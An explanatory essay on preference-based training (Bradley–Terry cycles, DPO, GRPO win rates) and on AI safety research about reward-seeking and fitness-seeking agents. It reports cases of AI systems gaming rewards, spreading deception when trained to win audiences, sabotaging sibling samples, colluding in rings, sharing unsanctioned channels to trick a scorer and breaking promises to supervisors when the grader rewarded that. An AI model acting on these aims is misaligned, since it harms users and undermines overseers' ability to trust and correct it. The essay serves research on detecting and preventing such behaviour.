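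In the cycle, suppose that half the sampled responses are A and a quarter each are B and C. C beats A, the most common response, so it has the highest average chance of winning, 54%. The fitted scores are about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B. The model therefore predicts that most labellers prefer C to B, although two thirds of them prefer B. If B were the most common response, A would have the highest score, and if C were, B would. If a developer repeatedly trained a policy to maximize the score, collected new comparisons from it and refitted the scores, the policy could go round the cycle indefinitely.

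A prompt offset leaves every margin unchanged, but here the margins themselves depend on the data, so a developer can't solve the problem by fixing a zero point. A preference model that reads both responses avoids it in principle, because the correct answer for A against B doesn't depend on how often C appears. With limited data, such a model is still less accurate on pairs that are rare in training.

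Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is more stable than the result of maximizing a reward. If the groups of labellers behind a cycle change slightly in size, the equilibrium shifts slightly, but a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response can switch to a different response. This comparison leaves out the drift penalty in real RLHF, which prevents such jumps because nearly equal scores barely move the policy away from the reference model.

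Maximizing the average score and maximizing the win rate can conflict even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another of the researchers' examples, three responses have scores of 0, ln 2 and ln 9, and a constraint forces the policy to give the weakest response twice as often as the best one. A policy that gives the weakest response two thirds of the time and the best one a third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middle response averages only 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of its comparisons with the first policy. A response with a very high score can raise the average a lot, but it can win at most one comparison each time it is sampled.

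### Reward hacking in image generation

In reward hacking, a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality the reward should measure gets worse. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO. The images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps with HPSv2 as the reward model, and gradually became unnaturally dark with UnifiedReward.

They blame the rescaling step. Images for the same prompt often get nearly equal scores, so dividing by their small standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages. To test whether win rates help, they kept UnifiedReward as the reward model and changed only how its scores become rewards. They compared the scores of every pair of images in a group of eight and trained on the resulting win rates.

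| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both benchmarks test whether images match their prompts. The conversion improved the UniGenBench score by only 0.70 points, and switching to a judge that scores two images together added another 5.14, so the gain in benchmark scores came mostly from the better judge. The evidence that the conversion reduces reward hacking comes mainly from the sample images, where the drift towards darkness was much weaker.

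Wang and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete, because their method rescales win rates in the same way as scores. Evenly spaced scores give exactly the same advantages as the win rates computed from them, however small the gaps. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight with no ties, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, compared with 2.65 when one score is higher than seven equal ones. If a policy generates one image that the reward model greatly overrates, training on win rates therefore reinforces that image less. This could explain part of the improvement, though the experiment doesn't test it.

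The method tolerated some errors by the judge. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the verdicts, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the score from training on UnifiedReward. Random errors partly cancel over many comparisons, but a bias present in every comparison does not, and training on win rates reinforces it just as training on scores does.

### Several dimensions of preference

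*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines sibling comparisons with a preference model that can represent cycles. The simplest form of this model places each response on a circle. If two responses have angles θ₁ and θ₂, the first beats the second with probability σ(λ sin(θ₁ − θ₂)), where λ is a positive weight. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, and with λ = 1 each one beats the next 70% of the time. The full model adds up the weighted scores from several such two-dimensional parts, which may capture different aspects of quality.

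The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. For each part, the method averages each response's scores against the other seven and rescales these averages within the group. It then combines the parts into one advantage. Rescaling each part separately keeps any one of them, such as a preference for length, from dominating just because its scores are larger. If a monitor detects that the differences between responses are becoming concentrated in one part, it reduces that part's weight and strengthens the drift penalty.

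After three passes through the data, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Its answers were also shorter. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the Bradley–Terry version had already peaked and was getting worse. All the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge.

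The ability to represent cycles probably isn't the main reason for the gain. One two-dimensional part is enough to represent a cycle, but the method reached only 44.2% with one part, compared with 56.5% with three. Two other training methods did slightly worse with the new preference model than with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, and their answers became longer. Comparing responses with their siblings didn't prevent reward hacking. Without the monitor, the win rate fell as training continued, and by the fifth pass it was 8.7 points below that of the monitored version.

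### Training to win an audience

A win rate measures how often the judges of a comparison prefer a response. If buyers choose a misleading sales pitch over an honest one 55% of the time, the misleading pitch has the higher expected reward, and training makes it more common. El and Zou (2025) studied this incentive in *Moloch's Bargain*, using language models to simulate customers choosing between sales pitches, voters choosing between candidates and social media users choosing between posts. They trained open models with 8 billion parameters on the winning messages and measured the models' success and misconduct.

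| Setting | Gain in competitive success | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

Misconduct increased even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The 188.6% increase on social media, which looks the most alarming, must be relative to the starting rate, and a large relative increase is easier to reach when that rate is low.

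El and Zou trained their models to imitate winning messages rather than using reinforcement learning on win rates, so the study is evidence about the incentive and not about any particular algorithm. It also doesn't show that comparison causes the deception. A model rewarded for the absolute number of sales might learn to deceive customers too, and testing this would require training the same model both ways with the same audience. Real customers, who can return a product or stop trusting a seller, may punish deception more than simulated customers that read a single message.

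## What an agent that aims to be preferred would do

A model can write responses that people prefer without aiming to be preferred. Preference training, including training with a margin loss, changes the probabilities of responses whether or not the model has goals. Some AI safety researchers nevertheless expect that a capable model may come to choose its outputs by predicting how they will fare in training. If margin-based training produced such an agent, its behaviour would depend on which training outcome it wanted.

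### Four aims that usually coincide

Such an agent could aim for a high reward, meaning a high score for its response. It could aim to be chosen over the comparator, whatever the scores. It could aim for training to reinforce its behaviour, making that behaviour more probable. Or it could aim for the developer to deploy this version of the model. A good response normally serves all four aims, but sometimes the best response depends on the aim.

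Aiming for a high reward and aiming to be chosen can lead to different answers when an answer's score is uncertain. Suppose a cautious answer always scores 6, while a risky one scores 10 with a probability of 40% and 4 otherwise. The risky answer averages 6.4, so an agent that aims for a high reward picks it. But it loses to the cautious answer 60% of the time, so an agent that aims to be chosen over a cautious answer gives the cautious one too.

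Because of likelihood displacement, training can make a response less probable even though it was chosen. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, most pairs had a refusal as the chosen response, yet the models came to refuse less often. An agent that aimed to be chosen would have succeeded on those pairs, but if it aimed to make refusing more probable, having its refusals chosen would have worked against that aim.

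Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that the probability of correct responses may hardly rise, or even fall, during GRPO training.

How much displacement matters to an agent that aims for reinforcement depends on what the agent counts as its behaviour. If "Yes" loses probability to the same word with a space in front, an agent that aims to keep agreeing loses nothing, but one that aims to preserve that exact token loses a lot. Catastrophic displacement defeats both aims, while benign displacement like this defeats only the narrower one.

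Developers test a trained model before they release it, and they may retrain or discard one that misbehaves. If they do, even a behaviour that training made very probable has no influence on the released model. An agent that aims to be deployed would therefore give up reward to avoid being retrained or discarded.

### What each training method would recommend

An agent can influence training only through what it writes. In DPO on fixed pairs, the policy writes nothing while it trains, so it has no chance to pursue an aim. It gets a chance if the developer samples new pairs from the policy and trains again. The table compares this method with two kinds of reinforcement learning. Siblings are the other responses the policy writes to the same prompt.

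| | DPO on fixed pairs | Bradley–Terry reward model, then reinforcement learning | Comparison among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What strengthens a behaviour | Being more typical of chosen than of rejected responses, plus side effects of shared weights | Scoring above the baseline for the prompt | Winning more comparisons than the siblings do |
| Can the agent affect the comparator? | No | Only if sibling scores set the baseline and a channel connects the siblings, or indirectly through a learned baseline | Only through a channel to the siblings or the judge |
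| Aim: high reward | Nothing to do, since no response receives a reward | Write what the reward model scores highest, including what it overrates | Write what the judge prefers, since the reward is the win rate |
| Aim: being chosen | Nothing to do, unless its responses become new pairs | Write what will probably outscore the other samples | Beat the siblings, or spoil their chances |
| Aim: reinforcement | Nothing to do, but in new pairs avoid beating responses much like its own | Stay reliably above the baseline | Win while most siblings lose |
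| Aim: deployment | Behave well in the developer's tests | The same, even at a cost in reward | The same, even at a cost in reward |

### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay that Alex Mallen wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, describes a family of agents with aims like these. Fitness here means success at being selected, either by training or by the developer's choice of a model. Mallen starts from the idea that very different motivations can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour. A fitness-seeker wants selection for its own sake, or wants something that leads closely to selection, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected so that it can pursue a long-term goal later. A patchwork of narrower drives could also produce behaviour that scores well.

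Mallen argues that a single goal may have an advantage over a patchwork of goals because training strengthens it in more situations. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to reason that being selected is only a means to that goal. This extra reasoning never changes what the model does in training, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and he presents his types as idealized cases.

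Mallen describes one type of agent that wants reward on the current episode, which he defines as the set of actions that share a reward. Another type wants the highest return on each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. If the only reward comes at the end of a response, as is usual for language models, he expects the two types to behave identically.

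Aiming for reward and aiming for reinforcement can lead to different choices when the algorithm limits its updates. PPO usually prevents the probability of an action from changing by more than about 20% in one step. Suppose a result 2 points above or below expectation reaches this limit. A response that always does 2 points better than expected becomes about 20% more likely each time. A response that does 10 points better half the time and 2 points worse the other half is 4 points better on average, but the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. An agent that aims for reward would choose the erratic response, and one that aims for reinforcement would choose the steady one. Mallen adds that the agent might instead keep caring about return but lose interest in very large amounts of it.

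The aims also differ in how easily a developer could notice them. Mallen proposes an "honest test", in which the developer gives the model real control over its own training in an isolated environment and truthfully tells it so. An agent that cares only about current reward should set the reward to its maximum, even if this ruins its chances of deployment. An agent that aims for deployment would leave the reward alone to hide its aim. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer. Training against bad results could also backfire by teaching the model not to believe such offers or by selecting for agents that aim for deployment.

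### Sabotage among siblings

In an appendix, Mallen briefly describes a zero-sum reward-seeker, which wants to get more reward than other attempts at the same or similar inputs. Of the types he describes, this is the closest to an agent that aims to be chosen. He suggests that if one response in a GRPO group sabotaged the others' rewards, training would select for the sabotage.

The incentive comes from how GRPO measures each response against its group. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a value model, a separate network that predicts the expected reward. If the policy writes eight programs for one task, and each gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, a passing program's advantage depends on how many of the eight pass.

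| Programs that pass | Reward of a passing program | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.65 |

An agent that aims for a high reward has no reason to interfere, because its reward is 1 in every row. An agent that aims for reinforcement or for beating its siblings does better when more of them fail.

Sabotage could spread without any agent aiming at it. Suppose the developer samples two programs per task, each normally passes 80% of the time, and a saboteur cuts the other's chance to 40%. Each program's advantage is its reward minus the other's. When a saboteur is paired with an honest program, the saboteur's advantage averages 0.4 and the honest program's averages −0.4. When two programs of the same kind are paired, both average zero. Sabotage therefore keeps spreading, and the pass rate falls from 80% towards 40%.

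A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the response being scored, and sabotage breaks this condition by lowering the saboteur's own baseline. If the developer had fixed the baseline in advance, training would not favour sabotage, because harming a sibling doesn't raise the saboteur's own reward. A value model is an intermediate case. It learns from past rewards, so sabotaging attempts at similar inputs would eventually lower its predictions. Mallen thinks training might select for this too, but the benefit would arrive late and would go to every response to those inputs.

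The argument applies only if there is a channel between the samples. In ordinary GRPO, the policy writes each response without seeing the others. A channel could exist if the responses run code on a shared server or use a shared file system. Separate environments do not guarantee isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes came to share an unsanctioned channel during an OpenAI hacking test in July 2026. Those agents worked together to trick the scorer, so the case shows that a channel is possible but is not an example of agents sabotaging one another.

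If a judge reads two responses side by side, an agent could also make the other response look worse by including false claims about it in its own. This wouldn't work with a judge that scores each response separately. In DPO on fixed pairs, the policy has no way to make the rejected response worse, because that response is stored text.

A developer might also notice the effect of sabotage, since it halves the average reward in the two-program example, whereas ordinary reward hacking raises it. But the pass rate can fall for many reasons, and the developer would still have to identify the right one.

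### Whether zero-sum agents would collude less

Mallen suggests that zero-sum reward-seekers might be less likely to collude. A possible reason comes from his discussion of other fitness-seekers. Copies of a model might cooperate to seize control of the reward system, trusting that whichever copy gains control will reward the others. An ordinary reward-seeker loses almost nothing by keeping that promise, but an agent that wants to be ahead shrinks its own lead each time it rewards another copy.

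If all eight programs in the group agree to fail on purpose, their advantages are zero. The agreement is unstable because any program that breaks it and passes gets 2.65. But two programs that sabotage the other six get 1.73 each, compared with zero when all eight pass. In groups of more than two, relative rewards can therefore encourage small alliances.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) found rivalry and alliances together in a simulation of peer review, where 50 language model agents submitted and reviewed papers over ten rounds. The agents included two rings of five, whose members could boost each other's papers. In one version of the game with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring members sabotaged outsiders' papers in 75% of their chances, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. Members also supported their allies' papers in at least 88% of chances. When the researchers told members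 to count only their own papers, the sabotage rate fell to 39%, so much of the sabotage seems to have served the ring. The agents' incentives came from the rules of the game, not from training.

Developers worry most about a different kind of collusion, in which one copy of a model monitors another and hides the other's misbehaviour. The two copies are not responding to the same input, so a zero-sum aim gives the monitor little reason to help or harm the other copy. Mallen already expects ordinary reward-seekers to report misbehaviour, because hiding it risks their own reward and gains them nothing. He expects this to fail once attacks become too subtle for developers to recognise, because reporting them would then bring no reward.

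### Why training may not instil any such aim

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it.

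Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at that moment, so the updates strengthen heuristics for finding trash and dropping it in the bin. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason not to press the button, since the resulting updates might make it care about button presses instead.

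In response to the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that optimize for it.

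His argument applies more strongly to relative aims. A policy writing a response doesn't have the competing response in its context, so it is unlikely to compute how to beat it, and an update can't strengthen a computation that never occurs.

DPO leaves even less room for an aim, because it resembles supervised learning more than reinforcement learning. It trains on stored examples with a classification loss and never rewards the policy for something it did. The policy may not even have written the chosen responses. In the Olmo 3 reasoning data, for example, Qwen3-32B wrote them. On this view, the policy does not literally win a comparison, and training only changes which text is probable.

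### The reply from behavioural selection

Mallen's essay for Redwood Research builds on what he calls the behavioral selection model, a way to work out which patterns of thought lead to actions that make training keep those patterns. Part of Turner's point holds in this model, because a patchwork of drives, none of them aimed at reward, can be as well adapted to training as a reward-seeker.

The disagreement is about what happens when a response can earn reward without completing the task. In Turner's example with the red object, this never happens, so training can't distinguish an agent that aims for reward from one that aims to complete the task. Real graders make mistakes, such as accepting a program that passes the tests without doing what was asked. Wherever the model can recognise such a mistake, the agent that aims for reward scores higher, and the update favours it. Which side is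 right therefore depends largely on how often training contains these cases and how often the model exploits them.

Turner limits his claim to reinforcement learning methods like PPO and REINFORCE. He grants that training on a broad mixture of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, since such thinking would be useful in all of them, and says he had not yet analysed models that start from text pretraining. Today's language models are pretrained on text and then trained on a broad mixture of tasks. They already know what graders and unit tests are when reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen thinking about them.

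This reply gives less support to relative aims. Without a channel, the response most likely to beat its siblings is usually also the one with the highest expected score, so training rarely favours one aim over the other. Gambles are an exception, but training on them would teach an attitude to risk, which a model can have without any concept of siblings. If the two aims produce the same behaviour, the simpler one seems more likely to emerge, and aiming for a high score is simpler than aiming to outscore unseen siblings.

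The reply also partly applies to DPO. A computation that predicts what the labeller would like can reduce the loss on every pair, so training can strengthen it. But this computation doesn't require the model to represent the rejected response as a rival. The model also isn't acting during training, so DPO never tests what the model would do to win.

### Measuring reward-seeking

In July 2026, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that tries to satisfy the grader looks the same as one that tries to satisfy its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the models'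 beliefs to create a conflict between the two.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is a coding style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

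where R is the rate at which each copy uses f. Changing only the belief about the grader would not have worked, because a model might adopt the style after inferring that users like it too. The documents therefore always set the grader against another authority, which was either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rival authorities. When the documents described a conflict between two of those rivals instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any authority. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

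They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Belief that the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

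The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The documents that tied reward to finishing the task barely changed its rate of broken promises, while the documents that tied reward to honesty changed it a lot.

The method also detected a difference that the researchers had not created themselves. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On a test of Python style, the trained version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap of a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

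These results count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, since the model's behaviour increasingly followed the grader over the developer during a production run. They are compatible with his weaker expectation that agents will have some secondary interest in reward. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so they couldn't tell whether a small gap in a new model meant little reward-seeking or a poor set of documents. Their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal. The study is also weak evidence about DPO because the training was reinforcement learning for capabilities.

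### No direct test of relative aims

The experiment does not distinguish an agent that aims for a high score from one that aims to beat other attempts. The models learned from its documents what the grader liked, but not that a score depended on how other attempts did, so both agents would have shown the same gap.

No published experiment appears to test whether preference training, or reinforcement learning with sibling comparisons, makes a model aim to beat the responses it is compared with. Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to test this by teaching one copy of a model that the grader scores each response alone, and another copy that the grader ranks sibling responses against each other. They could then offer both copies a choice between a safe answer and a gamble, as well as a chance to interfere with another attempt.

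The closest experiments give models a relative objective in the prompt. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), several agents work side by side, and a peer's success lowers an agent's own reward. Some agents interfered with a peer's part of the work when they were losing and saw the peer as the obstacle. In one setting, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that the peer was blocking at the time. The Claude 5.5 models never interfered. Because the prompt supplied the objective, the results show what some models do with such an aim, but not whether training would create it.

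Other studies look for relative preferences that models already have. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) uses a game of dividing points to test whether models care about their own total or about how it compares with another player's. In an economic study for the Federal Reserve Board, Palmer (2025) found that most models split money equally and seemed to dislike inequality more than people usually do, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to be ahead. But hiding the social context in the prompt reliably moved the models towards maximizing their own payoff, so a model's choices in such games may reflect the wording as much as any lasting aim.
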